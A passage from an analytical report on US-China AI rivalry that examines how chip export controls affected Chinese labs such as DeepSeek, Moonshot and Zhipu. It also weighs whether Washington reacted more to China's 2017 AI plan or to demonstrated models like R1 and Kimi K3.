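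By the formula above, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a twofold disadvantage in computing power if effective computing at the frontier grows fourfold a year, or a fivefold disadvantage if it grows sixteenfold. The real shortage of chips could be larger, because Chinese companies also learn from published research and, if the accusations are true, from copying American models' answers.

The controls probably caused some of the lag. Companies that wait for chips, rent them abroad or redesign their software around weaker ones would very likely have moved faster in an open market. But Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after them. The evidence favours a delay of months, though how many is unknown.

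The clearest signs of delay come from November 2026. The new rule requires a licence for data centres outside the United States to supply Chinese customers with large amounts of advanced American computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could push the release into 2027.

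A source told The Business Times that Zhipu was already late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, so chips don't explain the whole delay. The accounts of Moonshot's and Zhipu's plans are anonymous and mostly forecasts, and companies hoping for an exemption have a reason to exaggerate the damage. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China". According to Tao, CNBC reported that the chip rule and the limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

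OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in both obstacles. But Zhipu's delay is some evidence for their complaint about distillation, since a company that didn't rely on distillation wouldn't fall behind schedule when distillation became harder.

### Whether the controls made Chinese models expensive

By American standards, the chip export controls did not fail. After years of controls, The Business Times still describes building competitive models at much lower cost as a key advantage of Chinese companies. A $175 million cluster for V4 Pro would be a serious but not impossible expense for DeepSeek, and the company could reuse the chips for its next model.

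The controls probably made the same models more expensive than they would have been. DeepSeek had to pay engineers to work around the H800's limits. Other Chinese companies have had to rent computing power abroad and accept the risk that Washington would cut it off. Kok and colleagues report that since the November rule, banks have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre meant for ByteDance, and that Alibaba has warned it could scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Figures like V3's $5.576 million include none of these costs, so nobody can say how much the controls add to the price of a model.

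The Chinese government is also responsible for some of the scarcity. It has urged companies to buy domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had some American licences. A chip shortage at a Chinese lab in late 2026 therefore couldn't be attributed to American controls alone.

### How widely Chinese companies can run their models

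Atalan made the best case for the controls within weeks of R1's release, arguing in a commentary for CSIS that they could not stop innovation but would "surely limit" the growth of China's AI industry, because answering users' questions takes a lot of computing even when training does not. Efficiency doesn't remove this limit, because a company that learns to serve four times as many users with each chip can still serve only a tenth as many as an equally efficient rival with ten times the chips.

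Kimi K3 fitted that prediction. Within days of releasing the model, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have the capacity to serve them. K3 was also the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison, producing about 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, could be part of the reason. Any company can run short of capacity after an unexpected success, but one with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips can buy or rent more capacity more easily.

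The shortage has since spread. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that China's top chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. He expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from those rivals.

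DeepSeek has tried to make its models need less computation and memory. For a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and stores 10% as much data about the preceding text. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) says that DeepSeek has also adapted V4 to Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that a Beijing institute got the smaller version, V4 Flash, working on more than eight kinds of chip.

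A model can run on a chip but run poorly. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, describes serving software that only partly matches the features of the Nvidia version, to a degree that varies by release. Still, Chinese chips are best at running models, so the limit on serving customers should ease as Huawei and others make more chips.

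The controls limit Chinese companies much more than Chinese models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing the weights of one it has already trained. Once it does, companies in other countries can run the model on Nvidia chips they bought legally. When Moonshot ran out of capacity in July 2026, it was about to publish K3's weights, which would let American hosting companies serve the customers it was turning away.

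## How Washington responded to China's earlier statements about AI

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, seven and a half years before DeepSeek released R1. American officials could read it in English from 1 August, when a group of China specialists posted a translation. The plan set a date by which China meant to lead the world in AI, so it had a good chance of alarming Washington if any statement alone could.

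### What Beijing declared

In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan has three deadlines, each with a goal for technology and targets for the size of the industry.

| Deadline | Goal for technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
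| 2030 | China is the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year to get from the 2020 target to the 2030 one.

The technology goals for 2020 are so vague that a government could fall short and still claim success, because nobody can measure whether a country is in step with advanced levels. The industry targets are firmer, although officials can change what they count as the core of the industry.

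The plan described China's weaknesses more frankly, saying that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, trailed in high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. This is easier to believe than the goals, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have left it out. It also gave Chinese ministries an argument for more money. The plan called for open-source sharing and for civilian and military researchers to use each other's results, two principles that look more significant now than they did then.

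Chinese leaders repeated the ambition for years. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China had to be in the front rank of AI theory and hold the high ground in core technologies. The five-year plan of March 2021 put AI first among its frontier technologies and committed China to raising national research spending by more than 7% a year. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy. Outsiders could later check only the research spending promise against published accounts.

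### Orders and money behind the plan

China could announce the 2030 goal without committing itself to meeting it, and *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the translators' own analysis, gives several reasons to discount the plan. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, likened it to a child's list for Santa, with little on how to achieve its aims beyond spending money. Some phrases were meant to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry had pushed the plan partly to stay relevant as its influence waned.

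But the plan's main readers were Chinese officials, for whom it was more like an instruction. Creemers warned against assuming it would have no practical effect, because leaders stake political capital on such documents and put considerable resources into carrying them out. Elsa Kania, another translator, pointed to the plan's detailed agenda and significant funding.

China's follow-up over seven months supported that warning. By February 2018, the science ministry was running an office with 15 other agencies to carry out the plan, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The main economic planning agency had set out requirements for 2018 projects in facial recognition and AI chips. At least five large cities and six provinces had issued AI policies. A high-tech zone in Wuhan had set aside 200 million yuan a year, about $30 million, for recruitment and innovation.

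Some of the activity was existing work under a new label. The Chinese government named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFlytek to a "national team" and gave each a field to lead, but all four were already working in those fields. The amount of spending is also hard to determine. *The New York Times* reported that the city of Beijing had committed $2 billion to an AI park, but New America's analysts saw no sign of major resources behind the park and expected AI companies to prefer districts where the industry was already established.

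China's record also gave Americans reason to be sceptical. New America's analysts noted that earlier national drives on the "internet of things" (2008) and "big data" (2013) appeared to have petered out. It was therefore reasonable to withhold judgement on the plan in August 2017, but much less so by February 2018, when ministries and local governments had begun to spend money and staff time that a purely symbolic plan would not have required.

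### Silence at the White House

In February 2018, six months after China released its AI plan, the *Times* reported in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* that AI specialists in American companies and universities were still waiting for direction from Washington. The White House science office had no director, and four of its senior posts were empty. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, was running it.

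Kratsios rejected the criticism. He told the *Times* that AI had been a priority "since Day 1" and that the agencies made most AI policy while the White House coordinated. The administration also said that federal spending on AI had reached $3 billion in 2017, up from about $1 billion in 2015, but it conceded that the two figures were not comparable because it didn't know how its predecessor had calculated its figure.

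Critics emphasized a proposed cut to AI research at the National Science Foundation, which funds most of the basic computer science research at American universities. The foundation's 2018 budget request, *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, would have cut funding for the division that covers AI by 10.3%, from $194.80 million to $174.75 million.

The proposed cut can't show how the White House reacted to the Chinese plan, because the request came first. The administration sent it to Congress on 23 May 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's FY2018 Budget Request for the National Science Foundation*, and Beijing published its plan two months later. The request also didn't single out AI, since every division of the computing directorate faced the same 10.3% reduction. It suggests instead that basic research was a low priority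 for the White House that spring.

Congress never accepted the cut. The House Appropriations Committee rejected most of it on 17 July, three days before the plan came out, and the Senate Appropriations Committee did the same on 27 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation*. The final bill, signed in March 2018, raised the foundation's budget by $295 million, or 4%.

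Lawmakers attributed the increase to concern that "China and other competitors are outpacing the United States" in research spending, according to their explanatory statement, quoted in *Final FY18 Appropriations* (Wolfe, 2018). They took this from the foundation's own statistical report, not from the AI plan. Congress was reacting to what China had spent, which is stronger evidence than what China said it would achieve.

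### Schmidt's warning

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the best-known American to treat the plan's goals as credible. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Speaking in Washington in November 2017, he said China planned to catch up with America by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* reports that he himself expected America to keep its lead for five years and China then to catch up extremely quickly.

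Schmidt overstated the plan. Its goal for 2025 was for some technologies and applications to lead the world, which falls well short of being better than the United States. Other Americans were careless with the plan too. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, wrongly dated it to 2016.

Schmidt wanted Washington to fund basic research and stop keeping foreign researchers out. He pointed out that Iran produces some of the world's best computer scientists and that American rules barred them. Both policies would have helped Google, and he had opposed Trump on immigration before. But he had evidence beyond the text of the plan. In May he had watched Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go, and was struck that all the leading Chinese computer scientists had come to see it.

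### Allen's argument about Sputnik

Gregory Allen, the analyst who later wrote about DeepSeek for CSIS, was at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in 2017. That December he discussed Schmidt's warning in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He recalled that some people in the military and Silicon Valley had "scoffed" at the plan that summer, saying that Chinese companies and scientists could copy but not innovate.

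Allen did not name the people who scoffed, so it is hard to know how many there were or how senior they were. He was well placed to hear them because he had co-written a study of AI and national security for a US intelligence research agency. But he was also trying to persuade readers that America was complacent, and he gave China's target date for world leadership as 2025 instead of 2030.

His explanation of why the plan failed to alarm people is better than his dates. He argued that Sputnik frightened the United States into action because Americans learned from it both that rockets were a critical technology and that their country was behind in them. Either lesson alone would have caused little alarm, since a country can ignore a rival's lead in something unimportant and feels no urgency about an important technology in which it is ahead.

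At most, the 2017 plan could teach Americans that AI would decide future economic and military strength. It described China as lagging, which was the opposite of what would have scared them. A reader who believed the plan could reasonably have concluded that the United States had until 2030 to respond.

Allen thought China had already had its own Sputnik moment in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and showed the Chinese both that AI mattered and that the West was ahead. Beijing published its plan about a year later. Kania told the *Times* that American policy reports from the last months of the Obama administration seemed to have prompted the plan, and the *Times* called the two governments' documents remarkably similar. Both explanations may be right. If Kania's is, a published statement can prompt a rival government to act after all, and fairly quickly.

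Allen's own evidence also complicates his argument. He noted that Baidu had built a speech-recognition system that outperformed people a year before any Western company did, and that Chinese programmers routinely won international competitions. Washington had reacted no more to these demonstrated abilities than to the plan. It seems that a demonstration has an effect only if people notice it, and DeepSeek's V3 drew little attention in the month after its release.

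He concluded that persuading the military and the technology industry might take a Sputnik moment, but that "if the United States waits for one it will likely be too late". Allen looked for firmer evidence than the text. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met foreign ministry officials, military AI researchers and company executives, according to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

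### What Washington did within two years

The White House ended its silence sooner than critics had feared, publishing a National Security Strategy in December 2017 that named AI as an important emerging technology. The strategy also accused China of combining AI with data to rate the loyalty of its citizens, C4ISRNET reported. It left the research to private companies.

Washington's steps on AI in 2018 cost little. The White House held its first summit on the subject in May. O'Brien (2018), in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, wrote that Trump had said little or nothing about AI, but saw his administration warming to it. Kratsios announced a new AI committee and said "We cannot be passive", according to Radu (2018), in *Which Countries Will Win the Global AI Race?*.

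The Pentagon went further on 27 June 2018, when Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to oversee almost all military AI work. Futurism reported that the Pentagon estimated the cost at about $1.7 billion over six years. In Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, describes the centre as a useful start in responding to China's, and to some degree Russia's, plans to dominate AI.

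Work's description overstates the plan's influence. GovAI's *JAIC* points out that Schmidt's advisory board had recommended such a centre in October 2016, nine months before Beijing published its plan. The American military also had its own uses for AI and had already used it in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). The Chinese plan may have sped up the decision, but Work complained that it had still taken too long and called the initial funding quite modest.

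The Pentagon's AI strategy names China but gives a different reason for concern. In the public summary, released in February 2019, the Department of Defense warned that China and Russia were making significant investments in AI for military purposes, which threatened to erode America's advantages. The National Science Foundation's budget also cited Chinese spending as the reason for concern.

A day earlier, on 11 February, Trump had signed the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which launched the American AI Initiative. The order never names China, as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) points out. It opens by declaring the United States the world leader in AI, which is nearly the opposite of how Americans reacted to Sputnik. It told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets but provided no new money.

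Congress did more than the president. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in August 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt later chaired. The commission's remit covered American competitiveness and foreign advances in AI but did not mention the Chinese plan. The commission was much blunter in its final report, in March 2021, warning that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It called for federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. But by then the commissioners had seen several years of Chinese results as well as the plan.

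The same act contained the Export Control Reform Act, which told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed new controls. The department listed AI as a candidate that November. New controls could be very costly, and officials at first imposed few of them. By early 2020, the only one on AI software covered programs that automatically analyse satellite and aerial images.

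A companion law gave the government more say over foreign investment in American technology companies. The argument for it predated the AI plan. Kania wrote on 1 August 2017 that Chinese investments in Silicon Valley AI start-ups were already fuelling debate in Washington about wider reviews of foreign investment. The Chinese plan that lawmakers named in the law was an older one, Made in China 2025. They ordered the Commerce Department to report on how closely Chinese investment followed it.

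### Made in China 2025

The State Council issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015 to modernise Chinese manufacturing, including robotics and semiconductors. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. Like the AI plan, it was a statement of ambition, yet American officials based an expensive policy partly on it.

In August 2017 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's treatment of American technology. Its March 2018 report repeatedly cited the Made in China 2025 plan. In June the office published a list of Chinese goods worth about $50 billion a year, which it said focused on industries that contributed to the plan or benefited from it. A 25% tariff on the first $34 billion took effect on 6 July. American importers paid the tariff, and American farmers lost sales when China retaliated.

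The plan helped determine which products the tariffs hit, which is the best evidence that Washington responded to China's statements. It is less clear that the plan caused the tariffs. They came three years later, after Americans had elected a president who campaigned on trade with China. The law behind the investigation also required officials to show harmful acts or policies, so they built their case on pressure to hand over technology, theft by hackers, and state-backed purchases of foreign companies, and used the plan to explain the purpose of these practices.

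The two plans also differed in whether they threatened specific companies. Foreign suppliers could estimate from the 70% target for Chinese components roughly how much business they stood to lose. The goal of becoming the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 put no particular company's sales at risk, so in 2017 no industry had a reason to lobby against it.

Premier Li Keqiang left Made in China 2025 out of his annual report in March 2019, after mentioning it in previous years. Beijing had evidently decided that talking about the plan was harming China. The tariffs did not make the plan a costly signal that observers could use to judge its sincerity, because they would have hit China just as hard if the plan had been a bluff.

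### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This was the most expensive American measure aimed at Chinese AI before DeepSeek became famous. Nvidia had already warned that an earlier notice covering the same chips put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, expected to lose at least $2 billion of revenue in 2023.

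No Chinese model had shocked the American public by then. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced a very large language model, Wu Dao 2.0, in June 2021, but few Americans outside the field noticed. OpenAI would not release ChatGPT for almost another eight weeks.

The U.S. government cited China's 2030 goal to justify a very costly rule five years after Beijing published the goal. Thea Kendler, the assistant commerce secretary for export administration, said in the announcement that China had put resources into supercomputing and sought to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

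Kendler then said that China was using these abilities for surveillance and military modernisation, and the rule itself is based on those uses. Officials also had recent Chinese advances to consider, though not in AI models. China tested a hypersonic weapon in the summer of 2021, and in July 2022 analysts found that the chipmaker SMIC was producing more advanced chips than most outsiders had thought possible. Beijing's stated goal helped explain why these achievements mattered, but it probably would not have led to the controls without them.

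That month's National Security Strategy described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the "technological power to do it". CSET summarised the planned response as investing at home, working with allies and strengthening the military.

The controls also count against part of Allen's theory, that Washington might not act until something showed it was behind. In 2022 the United States was comfortably ahead in AI, and its officials knew it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that September that staying a couple of generations ahead in critical technologies was no longer enough, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan had drawn only the first of Allen's two lessons, that the technology was critical, and that was enough to justify the controls.

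### How muted the reaction was

| Date | American measure | Cost | What officials pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | None | China's use of AI and data on its own citizens |
| March 2018 | Larger National Science Foundation budget | $295 million | China's research spending |
| June 2018 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | About $1.7 billion over six years | Military needs; Work, by then out of office, cited Chinese plans |
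| July 2018 | First tariffs on Chinese technology | 25% on $34 billion of goods | Technology transfer and theft; Made in China 2025 |
| August 2018 | AI commission, export-control law and investment law | Little at first | Foreign competition; Made in China 2025 in the investment law |
| February 2019 | American AI Initiative | No new money | American leadership |
| October 2022 | Chip controls | Billions of dollars in lost sales | Military use and surveillance; the 2030 goal |

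"Muted" fairly describes the White House in the first five months after July 2017, when it produced no strategy, left its science office half empty and said very little. The word fits Washington as a whole less well, because Schmidt, Allen and the translators were arguing loudly about the plan and congressional committees were protecting research budgets, although the committees had started before the plan appeared.

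From 2018 onwards, US tariffs and chip controls cost American companies a great deal, and both were in place long before DeepSeek released R1. But measures that can be traced to China's 2017 AI plan itself appear to have cost the US little. When officials spent money or gave up sales, they usually justified it by what China was buying, stealing or building, and cited Beijing's published goals to explain where this was leading.

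The plan's influence could still be larger than the documents suggest. Officials prefer to cite conduct because trade law requires it and because claims about conduct are easier to defend in court than claims about intentions. An analyst who first took Chinese AI seriously after reading the translation in August 2017 might have written a memo the next year about Chinese investment without mentioning the plan. But it is just as easy to overestimate the plan's influence. Relations between the two countries were getting worse for many reasons in these years, and much of what followed would probably have happened without the plan.

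## Whether capability moved Washington where words had not

China's 2017 AI plan drew no strategy from the White House for five months, while R1 had the president talking within a week. It is tempting to conclude that Washington discounts what China says and reacts to what it can do. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The 2017 plan and R1 brought comparable news about Chinese AI.
2. Washington reacted more strongly to R1.
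3. It did so because R1 was a revealed capability and the plan was only a statement.

### Whether the plan and R1 brought comparable news

The plan described where China wanted to be in 2030, while R1 showed what one private company could already do. An official who fully believed both would still have had more reason to hurry in 2025. So Washington may have reacted differently because the news was different, regardless of whether anyone could test the claims.

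A fairer comparison would use two pieces of news with the same content, only one of which could be tested. Two announcements in January 2025 came close. On the day DeepSeek published R1's weights, Moonshot AI reported similar mathematics scores for Kimi k1.5 but did not publish that model's weights. DeepSeek became famous in Washington and Moonshot did not. The theory of cheap talk would predict this, but Moonshot also had no hit app in America and was not blamed for a market crash. In the first week, when R1 stood out only because it could be tested, most of Washington ignored it too.

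A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. The plan and R1 both concerned whether China would rival the United States in AI, and the plan had given anyone who cared about that seven years' notice. Adam Thierer, the think-tank analyst who told Congress that R1 had stunned him, had known about the 2030 goal all along. But R1 was more urgent than the plan, which explains at least part of the difference in reaction, whether or not Washington responds more to capabilities than to words.

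### How Washington responded to Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 is the closest parallel to January 2025. It was another Chinese model close to the frontier, share prices fell again, and Trump was still president.

This time officials already had plans to draw on. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that during 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List and circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office considered an advisory about Chinese labs. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these efforts, but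 some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared.

The administration had also been discussing Chinese models before K3's release. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that it had promised to act against distillation. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that, two days before the release, a senior White House official signalled that executive action on open-source models was still possible.

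The day after Kimi K3's release, David Sacks called it "concerning" because it was the first Chinese model to lead Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on programming work. Sacks was no longer AI czar but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He blamed American restrictions on data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve new models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that Sacks had been recommending the same light regulation for years.

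On 22 July Michael Kratsios, now head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building K3 with restricted chips and copied answers. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand. Kratsios also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

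The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes the ministry's statement as Beijing's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot.

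The Information reported that week that, beyond Washington's accusations, the Bureau of Industry and Security was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips. However, an official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary.

The tougher proposals then met resistance from American companies. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, names Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as the main participants in weeks of debate. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two labs would persuade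 the White House and lock in their own position. Jensen Huang's first post on X, on 24 July, defended open models. The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

In early August the White House settled on a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Companies submit closed models voluntarily, and the framework explicitly exempts open models once they are public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

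On 8 September the administration followed with a warning in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the agencies' view that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. The late-2024 starting date puts some of the alleged copying before R1's release, which makes it a little more likely that DeepSeek's early models benefited. But the agencies gave one date for all six companies, so it doesn't show when DeepSeek began.

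By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In Congress, the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using certain foreign AI models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to a wider group of developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. It would also cover models that other developers had largely derived from theirs.

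Anthropic stopped customers from altering conversation histories in ways that exposed the model's reasoning, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that Anthropic estimated this cut the reasoning text available to copiers by 90% to 99%, but admitted that it lost revenue and risked disrupting honest customers. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

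In November the Commerce Department took two actions on chips, neither of which named Moonshot. Its rule on overseas data centres covered the kind of access that Kratsios had alleged in Thailand, though Dille treats the rule as a response to the Nvidia scandal. On 24 November the department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed to the Entity List. The case against Megaspeed dated from 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). K3 probably strengthened the argument for both measures, but officials had reasons for them before K3 existed.

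### Whether the reaction to R1 was larger

The ratings below are rough judgements. They cover what Washington did after each event, including measures that the event probably did not cause.

| Event | Speed of reaction | Volume of words | Costly responses within a year | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | Slow: five months to a White House strategy that named AI | Low from the White House, moderate from specialists | Low: more research money and a military AI centre, both with other causes | High: an official cited the 2030 goal to justify the 2022 chip controls |
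| V3, December 2024 | None in the first month | Very low until R1 | None that can be separated from R1's | High, but only through R1: critics of the controls relied on V3's cost and chips |
| R1, January 2025 | Fast: a Navy ban in four days, the president in seven | Very high | Moderate: the H20 restriction, mostly reversed, and the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban | Mixed: software bans spread, but the H20 restriction faded |
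| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Fast: Sacks in one day, a White House accusation in six | High | Low after 20 weeks: nothing aimed at Moonshot, perhaps some influence on the November chip measures | Too early to rate; still a subject of bills that autumn |

R1 clearly drew a faster and louder response than the 2017 plan. Comparing the volume of words is slightly unfair, because American officials talked far more about AI of every kind in 2025 than in 2017. A better measure would be how often they mentioned China when they spoke about AI, before and after each event. Even by that measure, the difference seems unlikely to disappear.

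Washington's export rules are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's models changed its policy. In the year after R1's release, it tightened its rules on the H20 chip and loosened them on the more powerful H200. From those two changes alone, it would be hard to tell that a Chinese model had alarmed the government.

Comparing only first-year reactions also favours sudden events and understates the plan's effect, since American officials still found its goal useful five years later.

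Officials drafted several restrictions in 2025 and then dropped them, which is the best evidence that R1 had a larger effect than the public record shows. Writing a rule takes lawyers and staff time, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech. In June, Malay Mail (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered listing DeepSeek more than a year earlier, within about five months of R1's release. Nothing similar is known to have followed the 2017 plan so quickly. But several of the abandoned proposals concerned Chinese models in general, and by the summer of 2025 Alibaba and others had given officials reasons for concern besides R1.

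### Rival explanations for the reaction

V3 is the strongest evidence against the idea that a revealed capability explains Washington's behaviour, because DeepSeek had published a strong model that anyone could test and Washington hardly noticed. The United States had also adopted the 2022 chip controls without an alarming Chinese model to prompt them. A revealed capability was therefore neither enough to produce a reaction nor always necessary for one. It could still have been essential in January 2025 if the other causes present then would not have produced a reaction without it.

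DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3. Conditions that were much the same on both dates can help explain why Washington was more excitable in 2025 than in 2017, but not why it reacted to R1 after ignoring V3.

Public interest in AI is one such background condition. By the time DeepSeek released either model, ChatGPT had been out for more than two years and millions of Americans had used a chatbot, so a senator could talk about a Chinese rival without explaining what the technology did. In 2017, most people had encountered AI through board games or voice assistants.

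Washington also had chip controls to argue about in 2025. Critics could call them a failure, supporters could ask for stricter ones, and both positions were easy to state. The 2017 plan could not be used in such an argument because the United States had no rules on AI chips at the time. The existence of controls in 2025 probably explains much of what officials and members of Congress chose to say after R1. But the same controls were in force when V3 came out, and DeepSeek had said it trained that model on H800s.

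Lobbying also stayed constant, at least over those few weeks. In 2017, no American company earned most of its money from selling access to AI models. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did, and Nvidia had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect. An administration source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open-source models. At that rate, almost any Chinese release would have come within a few months of such a proposal.

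The labs' financial interest was easier to see in 2026. Taboga records that around K3's release, futures tied to OpenAI's expected share price fell by 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic's fell by 1.8%, although few people may have traded them. Lobbying helps explain the outcry in Washington after K3, but according to the New York Times account, it also did much to stop sanctions.

Between V3 and R1, DeepSeek gained a reasoning model, its app became popular, share prices fell, and a new administration took office.

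Trump was president in both 2017 and 2025, so the president's identity can't explain the different reactions, but little else about the government was the same. His science office was half empty in 2017. In January 2025 he already had Sacks in charge of AI policy, and he ordered an action plan in his first week. New officials wanted examples to show that their predecessors had failed, and Lutnick's confirmation hearing happened to give senators a chance to ask about DeepSeek. V3 had come out the day after Christmas, when Biden's staff had less than four weeks left, so the change of administration may explain some of its neglect. But a fast reaction did not require a new administration, because Trump's officials had been in office for eighteen months when they responded to K3 within days.

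The app best explains the bans on government devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Governor Greg Abbott complained of "data-harvesting AI" when he banned DeepSeek in Texas. But the app does not explain why the House Select Committee wrote to the White House about H20 chips, and it does little to explain the reaction to K3, where officials complained about copying and chips.

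Falling share prices match the pattern of Washington's reactions most closely. R1 and K3 both coincided with market falls and drew loud reactions, while the 2017 plan and V3 came without market falls and drew no loud reaction. But the Navy banned DeepSeek three days before the R1 crash, and Sacks cited a coding test, not share prices, in his first comment on K3. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee also opened their joint investigation of Chinese models in April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4 without causing a crash.

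The crash also differs from the other rival explanations because R1 helped cause it. If R1's abilities led people to download the app and sell Nvidia shares, and officials reacted to that, then those abilities were still an indirect cause of what officials did. But most officials seem to have reacted to other people's alarm, whereas the theory of signals describes a government examining evidence about its rival and raising its estimate of the rival's strength.

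The ability to test R1 probably mattered more in the following weeks than on the first day. A false rumour about a Chinese breakthrough could have lowered share prices for a morning, but it could not have kept Washington interested once engineers tried the model and found it poor. Because R1's weights were published, sceptics in the Senate soon had little to say about its performance. R1's capability was probably one of several causes of the reaction, and a larger part of the reason it lasted.

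### How the response compares with Sputnik

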